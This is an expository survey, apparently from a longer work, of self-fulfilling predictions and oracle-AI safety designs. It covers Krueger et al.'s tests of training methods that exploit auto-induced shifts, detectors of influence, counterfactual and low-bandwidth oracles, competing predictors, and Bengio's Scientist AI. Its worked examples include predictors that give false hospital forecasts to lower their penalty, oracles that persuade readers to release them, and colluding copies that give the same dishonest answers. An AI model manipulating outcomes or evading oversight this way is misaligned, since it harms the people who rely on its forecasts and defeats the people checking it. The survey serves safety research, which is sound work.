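Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. But an exit poll nearly reveals the result, so it should discourage voters more than a forecast made weeks earlier. They also cite an experiment in which telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people who answered. In other experiments they cite, postcards with the same kind of message had no effect, though nobody could check whether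 people had read them. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, asked voters in the 2010 races for state governor how close they thought the election was, before and after showing them polls. Westwood and colleagues list work by Gerber's group among the null results.

Election forecasts clearly change what people expect and probably change turnout in some circumstances. None of these experiments measured whether a forecast changed who won, which is the outcome it predicts.

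### Search rankings and clicks

A search engine puts a result first because it predicts that people will want it, and people tend to click on whatever comes first. *Performative Power* (2022) introduces a measure of the largest effect a firm could have on people's behaviour through choices like this. The effect of any single choice is therefore a lower bound on this measure.

The paper applies this to search advertisements, using a 2015 observational study by Narayanan and Kalyanam. An advertisement in the second slot got 2.33 clicks per 100 appearances, and moving it to the first slot added 0.48, an increase of about 21%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the effect of position is a valid lower bound only if one user's clicks don't affect another's.

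An observational study has to separate the effect of an advertisement's slot from the effect of its quality. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, avoided this difficulty with a randomised experiment on online search, using a browser extension to estimate how a result's position affects clicks. A regulator could use the same method without access to the search company's systems, and one of the three researchers works for the Italian competition authority.

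In the 2015 figures, the effect of position is large enough for a ranking to confirm itself. Suppose one advertisement would get 10% more clicks than another in the same slot, but the engine starts with the better one in second place. The worse one gets 2.81 clicks per 100 appearances in first place, and the better one gets about 2.56 in second. An engine that learned from the raw counts would rate the worse one higher and keep it first. The correct ranking would also confirm itself. To detect a wrong ranking, the engine would have to correct for position or sometimes swap the two advertisements.

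Steering people with a ranking is easier than steering them with a forecast, because the ranking determines what they see. A newspaper that predicts a bank run still has to persuade its readers to act. The effect of ranking position is therefore weak evidence of how strongly people would respond to an oracle's answer.

### Tests of what training exploits

A system might never learn to use the effects of its forecasts, even if those effects are large. In 2019 Abram Demski argued that ordinary training discourages a network from answering one question badly to make a later one easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a test of almost exactly this case. Auto-induced shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's data that the system itself has caused. A system that can cause such changes can often improve its score either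 by predicting better or by making its future data easier to predict. The test was designed to find out which training methods lead a system to make its data easier to predict.

In the first test, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. With squared error, guessing zero for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to that loss but removes the other number's variance from the next round's loss. The predictor fails the test if it learns to accept a higher loss now to reduce its loss later.

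Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test, as Demski's argument implies they should. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the test, especially when the comparisons were frequent. A copy that happens to guess above 0.5 makes its own later rounds easier, scores well at the next comparison, and is duplicated. Treutlein and Hudson later warned on theoretical grounds that a search over training set-ups could bring back an incentive that ordinary gradients ignore, and this experiment had already produced an example.

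The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. In each round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. But a learner that always cooperates averages zero, while one that always defects loses half a point per round. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should all have defected. The basic method passed again, but population-based training often failed.

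Q-learning's failure was more surprising. The algorithm estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It did not select from a population and was not set to value future rewards, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues traced this to a correlation in its records: the learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its records of cooperating follow an earlier cooperation, when rewards are higher. Its estimate for cooperation therefore ends up about as high as its estimate for defection. A system can end up acting on its long-term influence without planning to, because its past actions skew the data it learns from.

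They also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, another got the benefit. This brought the failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, although in one setting with a small population the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news service. Recommending an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations visited less. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests more, and sped up changes in both their interests and the mix of users. The difference appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't learn to exploit these shifts. Rotating the learners didn't work well here. Krueger and colleagues emphasise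 that they built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the choice of training method can make a shift larger, but not how real news readers respond.

These systems are tiny compared with the models of 2026. The predictor in the first test consisted of two numbers, and the news recommender was a one-layer network. The tests are still useful because the experimenters knew exactly what an exploiting system would do. It is much harder to say what behavior would show that a language model was doing worse on one answer to do better on the next.

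Hudson and others have described in theory how a language model could come to use its influence. No published test seems to have found a deployed predictor, whether a language model or a simpler system, seeking out a distant self-confirming forecast. This is weak evidence that such behaviour doesn't occur, because few people seem to have looked for it. No one seems to have run the experiment on language models that Byrnes requested.

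Research from 2025 and 2026 examines whether text about misaligned AI affects the models trained on it. If a model misbehaves because its training data contained many stories about misbehaving AI, the stories have in a sense fulfilled themselves by changing the model directly. This doesn't require anyone to read a forecast and react to it, so these experiments don't measure a response function.

### Detecting influence in a stream of data

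Someone who runs a predictive model may not know whether its data are changing because of its predictions or for other reasons, such as a recession that alters who applies for loans. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for distinguishing these causes.

Their detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. A lender might approve everyone in one income band and refuse everyone in the next, then swap the two after a set period. If approvals attract similar applicants, the number of applicants in each band will grow only while the lender is approving that band. A recession is unlikely to follow the same schedule. The detector compares the changes under the two treatments and raises an alarm if a statistical test finds a difference.

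In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, the detector reliably found strong influence but often missed weak influence. When there was no influence, it still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call their false detection rates low, but they had set the statistical test's threshold at 1%, so some settings produced far more false alarms than that threshold would suggest.

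Gower-Winter and colleagues then used three real datasets, on drinking water, loans and credit card fraud. They knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a model influencing its own data, so they added the effect artificially. The detector worked almost perfectly on the water and loan data except when the effect was weakest. It did not detect the effect in the credit card data, where only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent.

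The simulations also show that monitoring a model's accuracy can miss a self-confirming predictor. A standard detector that raises an alarm when a model's errors increase never detected the influence, because the feedback could make the model more accurate. Once a model has reached a stable state, its data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect. The lender would have to look for the effect early or deliberately disturb the system later.

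The new detector disturbs the system it measures by giving some people predictions in a checkerboard pattern that has nothing to do with their case. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but hardly for hospital diagnoses.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A harmful prediction could most easily be mistaken for a good one in a hospital. Fybish and Susnjak use the earlier example of a model that predicts deaths as an illustration, not as a recorded case from a particular hospital.

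The usual checks could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that, of 200 seriously ill patients, 100 will die and 100 will live. With full treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would die, so the model would be right about 60 + 80 = 140 patients, or 70%. But if doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment from the first group, 90 of that group die instead of 60. The model is then right about 90 + 80 = 170 patients, or 85%, and its measured accuracy has risen by 15 points because 30 more people died.

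The arithmetic proves that a model's accuracy after deployment can't rule out harm, but it doesn't show that any hospital has harmed patients this way. To find out, someone would have to compare deaths among similar patients whose doctors did and didn't see the predictions.

Real medical records contain patterns that could lead to harm in the other direction if doctors acted on them. Krueger and colleagues cite 2015 work by Caruana and others on predicting which pneumonia patients are at high risk. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less because of the prediction, it would remove the cause of their good results.

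In that case, at least, the error would show up, because asthma patients would start to do worse than predicted. A model retrained on the new records would then predict a higher risk for them.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Until recently, few people would have changed their plans because of an AI's forecast of a political or economic event. By the summer of 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events.

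The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which relied on a statistical extrapolation from superforecasters' predictions that it had last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also objected in the spring that claims of parity rested on a preliminary ranking that left out the market questions. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. The institute's later results include the market questions.

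The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament for people and bots, shows how much depends on the software around a model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot combining a standard Claude model with a news search came 33rd among 1,130 human entrants in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a specialised system from the company Preseen came third.

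Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also tried two commercial systems. He asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system spent five minutes on the question, cited 212 sources, charged $8 and answered 7%. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring but can't show that the forecasts are right, which nobody will know until 2040.

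Being cheap and fast gives AI forecasts more influence than a small gain in accuracy would. A company that once hired superforecasters for a few major decisions can now ask an AI about every project, and thousands of people can receive nearly the same number. Alexander expects people to take a precise figure more seriously if it comes from an AI than from a person, but he doubts that better forecasts will change policy much, since people already ignore advice that an AI would give them for free.

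A reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed that the question about infections was circular. Whether rates fall depends partly on whether people install expensive air filters, and they may not bother if they read that infections will become rarer anyway. Another reader suggested giving two forecasts, such as a 10% chance if people make a serious effort and 1% if they give up.

Accuracy benchmarks can't measure how forecasts influence outcomes. ForecastBench takes many of its questions from records such as share prices, and a system's answers presumably reach too few people to affect those outcomes. Success on the benchmark therefore shows that a system predicts well when its forecasts have little influence. As people start to rely on these systems, it will become harder to tell whether a forecast was right because the system modeled the world accurately or because its users acted on the forecast.

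Betting offers an early sign that forecasts can influence outcomes. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months, though nobody has published an audit. The founder didn't expect to repeat this return, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Each bet on a mistaken price helps to correct it, so the forecast that the price is wrong becomes less true as people act on it.

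A trusted forecaster could defeat its own predictions on a much larger scale. Suppose it predicts poor returns for private equity funds, which invest in companies that aren't publicly traded. The funds have been choosing among six companies with expected returns of 14%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%, an average of 9%. Investors believe the forecast and withdraw half their money, so the funds keep only the three best companies and their average return rises to 12%. The forecast then appears wrong, although it may have been right about what would have happened if it hadn't been announced. If the forecaster recommends a share instead, buyers push up the price and the recommendation appears correct, at least until the company reports its earnings. Investors who judged the forecaster by these results would learn to trust it about shares and ignore it about funds, whatever its real skill at either.

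Alexander's reaction to one forecast is a small first-hand example of how such influence might begin. He asked both systems for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His movement had been putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he admits to an "uh oh" moment when he saw the number. He decided the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, and carried on. A donor who had not yet committed any money might have read the same 1% and given to something else.

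## Designs meant to keep a predictor from steering events

A forecaster gains nothing by influencing an event if it earns its score only when nobody reads its forecast. The counterfactual oracle, one of the two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017, works this way. After the oracle answers a question, a random device decides what happens next. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the device "erases" the answer, which means that no person ever sees it. An automatic program then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule:

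reward = I × S(answer, outcome)

Here I is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be erased, but only an erased answer can score, so it gives the answer that would score best if erased. An erased answer can't affect the outcome, so an honest answer again scores best. The oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because an answer that someone reads gets no score. This assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring program.

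### Answers about a world without the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on their 26 invented companies, with a small neural network that learned only from erased answers. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. Once investors had read an accurate forecast of the baseline, the company's profit was 30% higher than the forecast.

In May 2019 Armstrong showed that the design doesn't need a reward. His simpler version is a sequence predictor. Whenever the device erases one of its guesses, a special message e enters the series of observations. The predictor always gives its best guess on the assumption that e comes next. Write h for the history so far, o for the next observation, and p and p′ for any two guesses. The design works if

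P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′)

After an erasure, the content of the guess makes no difference to what happens. This no longer holds if information leaks, for example because an engineer glimpses the guess before the device erases it.

The same predictor can run the test for manipulation that Armstrong suggested, which compares a forecast that assumes erasure with one that doesn't. For the bank with a 20% baseline, the gap is 10 points if the second forecast is the fixed point at 10%, and 70 points if it is the fixed point at 90%. But the gap measures influence, which can be good, and a flood warning that saves a whole town also produces a very large gap.

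The counterfactual answer is useful for some decisions but not others. Suppose a river threatens a town of 10,000 people, and the mayor asks how many will be at home when the water arrives. If nobody reads the answer, nobody leaves, so the oracle's answer is 10,000. The mayor needs this number to decide whether to order an evacuation. It is useless to the manager of the emergency shelter, who needs to know how many beds to prepare after the mayor has read the answer and given the order.

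The drawback of this design is that when the device erases the answer about the flood, the mayor gets no warning and 10,000 people stay at home. If the engineers exempted floods from erasure, the oracle could get no reward for answering questions about floods well. The mayor would be tempted to ask a second oracle, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first oracle predicts that people will ask again after an erasure, its best answer describes a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

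People must also do whatever is necessary to find out the truth after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is meaningful only if doctors test the treatment when they haven't seen the forecast. Learning is also slow. If the device erases 1% of answers, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions.

### Later questions and other oracles

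The design also requires separate episodes, so that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that optimized its total score could use published answers to make later questions easier, and rare erasures would do little to prevent this. Suppose the device erases 1% of answers, and a distorted answer adds 0.04 to the oracle's penalty if erased. If published, it makes the next question easier, cutting the expected penalty there from 0.25 to 0.05 if that answer is erased. The distortion then raises the expected penalty on the current question by 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.0004, and lowers it on the next by 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.002, five times as much.

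*Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that many training methods would plausibly produce, by default, a model that cares only about the current question, but it reports no way to guarantee or test for this. One commenter thought this was so obviously the default that the alternatives hardly needed discussing. One of the post's writers replied that training on past data doesn't push a model towards this, because a model that cared about later questions would give the same answers on that data.

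Separating episodes doesn't help if other oracles exist. One participant in the debate pointed out that several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle for the same market, with random devices that erase answers at different times. Each oracle would then learn from outcomes that the others had influenced.

If two oracles forecast the profit of the company with a baseline profit of 6, investors can still read one forecast when a device erases the other. The profit is then 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast they read. Each oracle adjusts to the other, and both settle at 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent. If each oracle's device independently erases 1% of answers, both answers occasionally disappear together, but this lowers the forecasts only to about 10.4. They return to 6 if the two devices always erase at the same time, which would require rival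 groups to share a random number generator.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* illustrates the same problem with an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. The post also considers asking an oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, which would face the same question. Predicting a world in which nobody can build oracles would avoid this, but that world may be too unlike ours for the answer to be useful, and it can't supply any training data.

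A more practical suggestion in the post is to imagine a substitute that always gives the same forecast, and have the oracle predict what would happen after people read that forecast. Armstrong's simulation did this when it published a zero in place of each erased answer. The prediction is well defined, but it can depend on which substitute someone chooses.

### A short list of answers

The other design from 2017, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of possible answers. If a dangerous message must have some minimum length, the designers can allow only shorter ones. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" is very unlikely to persuade people to release it.

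Several safe answers may still add up to a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers (10 bits), assuming that messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) are safe. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. But if nobody can check one half without the other, the oracles might each contribute half of a harmful message and share the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and check separately. A single oracle that cares about its total reward could also spread a harmful message over several questions, so this design needs separate episodes too.

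Even when an oracle must choose from a short list of answers, its choice can affect what people do. For example, a "yes" may be enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want questions to be "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer.

Their example question, which share on a list will rise most in the next week, can easily fail this test. The reward is 1 if the chosen share comes first and 0 if it comes last. Suppose that without a forecast, a large company's shares would rise 8% and a small company's 6%. A recommendation adds 1 point to the large company's rise and 5 to the small one's, because a few buyers can move a small company's share price much further. If the oracle names the large company, its shares rise 9% and the small company's 6%. If it names the small company, its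 shares rise 11% and the large company's 8%. Both answers earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't favor naming the large company, whose shares would have risen most without a forecast.

### Asking what happens if

Another approach is to specify the reader's reaction in the question. John Maxwell's idea was to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the machine and any others like it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he added a second step, in which people who didn't like the answer could ask what would happen if they took a particular action. This needs no erasures, but the machine must reason about a situation that may never have occurred.

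In a comment on Maxwell's earlier post, Bunthut, who won Maxwell's prize, had already noted a problem with asking about an action A. The answer depends on the worlds in which people would do A. If they would mostly do A because the machine had made some worrying prediction, the answer describes the world after that prediction.

Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to fail if the central bank lends it money. The central bank makes 80% of these loans because an oracle has predicted trouble, and half of those borrowers fail anyway. The other 20% of loans are routine, and 10% of those borrowers fail. The correct answer to the question as asked is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. This figure would badly mislead an official considering a routine loan, who might refuse it even though the risk of failure is only 10%.

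Bunthut proposed asking only about actions that the questioner could take immediately after hearing the answer, before learning anything else. The answer then shouldn't depend on later predictions. But Bunthut doubted that this would work when many people act on their own machines' predictions, unless they coordinated.

A predictor that optimizes its score has a further incentive to mislead. Its answers can influence which action people choose, though not what happens after a given action. Hudson illustrates this with intensive care patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports both figures accurately, the hospital gives the care, and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If it instead predicts a 95% chance of dying with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. Only the 90% forecast is then scored, and the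 expected penalty falls to 0.09. The false forecast isn't penalized because nobody finds out what the care would have done.

Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) lets someone who consults a single predictor always take the action they prefer. Rules that favour particular outcomes can do better, but someone must first specify how good each outcome is.

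### Predictors that compete

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each one against the others. With two, the first predictor's score is

S(p₁, outcome) − S(p₂, outcome)

and the second's is the same with the sign reversed. Making the outcome more predictable raises both terms, so it no longer helps either predictor.

In the hospital example, suppose both predictors claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care and 90% without it. Their scores are equal, so each ends up with zero. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 20% for extra care, and the hospital goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, the patients get the extra care. The honest predictor then has an expected penalty of 0.16, while the other's is 0.16 plus 0.75², or about 0.72. The honest predictor wins by 0.56, so the shared lie isn't an equilibrium.

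Hudson's main theorem assumes at least two predictors that know the true probabilities, and a decision maker who follows this rule. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they most prefer. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only this zero-sum kind can guarantee this, and concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

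Forecasts about actions that nobody takes may still be wrong in equilibrium. The decision maker can make every forecast honest by choosing an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. But small errors would make the predictors disagree about every action, and the hospital would choose treatments for no medical reason. Hudson's more practical suggestion is to randomise among a few acceptable actions, which gives the predictors a reason to be honest about all of them.

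Long lists of actions are less of a problem. A decision maker could find the best of a million actions in 20 steps by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other. But the list must be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. A forecast can still influence what the diner orders, and so whether the forecast comes true.

The assumption that the predictors know the same things matters more. Suppose that treatment 1 saves 80% of patients and treatment 2 saves 70%. The first predictor knows both figures, but the second believes that treatment 2 saves only 50%. If both report what they believe, the hospital chooses treatment 1 and both predictors score zero. If the first predictor claims that treatment 2 saves 81%, the hospital chooses treatment 2 instead. The false claim adds 0.11², or about 0.012, to the first predictor's penalty,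 but the second predictor's error adds 0.04 to its own. The first predictor therefore beats the second by 0.028, while the patients' survival rate falls from 80% to 70%. A predictor can thus improve its score by steering people towards actions it understands better than its rivals.

Competition also works only on predictors whose goal is to win. Two copies of one model with some other goal could give the same dishonest prediction and each score zero, the same score they would get for being honest.

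Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose whichever action had the best forecast. Training deliberately let the predictor adjust for its influence on the user's choice. Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's benefit stopped growing at about the same time. With competition, accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising.

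In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Removing their incentive to do so, which amounts to training on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that the more accurate version gains when people take the action in question, so forecasts that had become stuck start to improve. All these tests used versions of one model as competitors, so the results don't show what happens when one predictor knows much more than another.

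### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Hudson's method needs a decision maker with a list of actions, which a newspaper's readers don't have. Any of several forecasts may come true if they read it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* compares two ways an oracle might deal with this. Suppose one fixed point gives outcome A a probability of 80% and another gives it 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected logarithmic score will publish 80%, because its expected score is −0.50, compared with −0.61 for 30%. An oracle that only reports what it believes has no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on some other feature of its design.

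Training on historical data doesn't distinguish between these two oracles, but the post gives one reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter. Both must work out the probabilities. A score-maximiser must also calculate what to report, and that extra step never improves its score in training.

The post's ideal is a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every effect of its own answer when choosing it. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one answer is right. But the post offers no method for training one. An oracle that doesn't recognise itself might also reach a fixed point through nested simulations like those Maxwell described. Nobody would have chosen that fixed point, which may be safer than letting the oracle choose, but it would be unpredictable.

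Forecasts that come true should tend to look good to the people who read them, because people can decide not to do something if an oracle predicts that they will do it and regret it. The post makes an exception for actions that make sense for each person but harm the group, such as selling shares when everyone expects the market to fall. Bank runs are another example, since a depositor who reads that a run is 90% likely is right to withdraw, even though all the depositors would prefer the other fixed point.

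Designers could tell the oracle to pick the best fixed point for humanity, but they would then have to define "best." According to the post, this brings back the problem that oracles were meant to avoid.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The paper concedes that even a purely predictive AI could end up choosing which self-fulfilling prophecies to provide. Bengio and his colleagues accept that someone must make that choice, but they want to take it away from the predictor.

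*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a more detailed design, which separates the predictor from the software that decides what to publish. The predictor learns from a fixed set of past data. Most of this data has the form "this source claimed X" instead of "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its initial assumptions and the data.

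Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward a predictor, or select one version over another, because of what happens after people read its forecasts. This rules out even the common practice of keeping the version that made the fewest errors after deployment. Engineers may record what happened after the forecasts were read and include it in the data for a new training run, but only as further facts to explain.

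The predictor also learns to treat publication as an action with effects. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, can ask it what would happen if the system published a forecast q. It looks for forecasts that satisfy

q = Q(event, if the system publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the real response function. If several forecasts satisfy it, the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none does, it can pick the one that comes closest.

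A guardrail may also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with publishing nothing. Suppose the harm is a bank run, its probability is 20% if the system publishes nothing, and the limit is 1. Publishing a forecast of 10% lowers the odds, so the guardrail allows it. Publishing 60% multiplies the odds by 6, and publishing 90% multiplies them by 36. These forecasts raise the logarithm by 1.8 and 3.6, so the guardrail blocks both.

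Among these designs, this is the clearest method for choosing which fixed point to publish, but it requires knowing how depositors would react to forecasts that no newspaper has printed. Past data may contain little evidence about that. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the data, though people may react differently when the stakes are real. The scaffold also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect one is enough here because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training.

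The ideal Bayesian predictor is provably consequence-invariant, meaning that if two possible futures are interchangeable under its initial assumptions, it treats them alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range confirms itself. A consequence-invariant predictor can't use this freedom to steer the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Real events rarely have such symmetries. A bank's survival and its failure aren't interchangeable, so this result probably wouldn't stop a predictor from favouring one of them.

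Their main safety theorem is about imperfect predictors. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount. Group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

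probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice. They also assume that the ideal predictor, used with the guardrail, would be safe.

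They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million has a blind spot for this kind of harm, that same predictor may make all 10,000 errors. Such predictors would still be rare, but there would be much less room for training to make things worse.

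*AI Safety* (2026) recommends the design as one part of a wider safety system and claims that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people. The design does remove an explicit reward for manipulation, but whether training could still favour a manipulative predictor by accident depends on C, which Bengio and colleagues assume is limited.

Nobody has yet built the full system. For example, Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the software that would label the data, but no finished algorithm. Their guarantee also covers only one predictor, and they leave interactions among several to future work. If the regulators of two banks each ran a Scientist AI, each scaffold would search for a forecast that stays accurate once published, while the other's forecast kept changing how depositors react.
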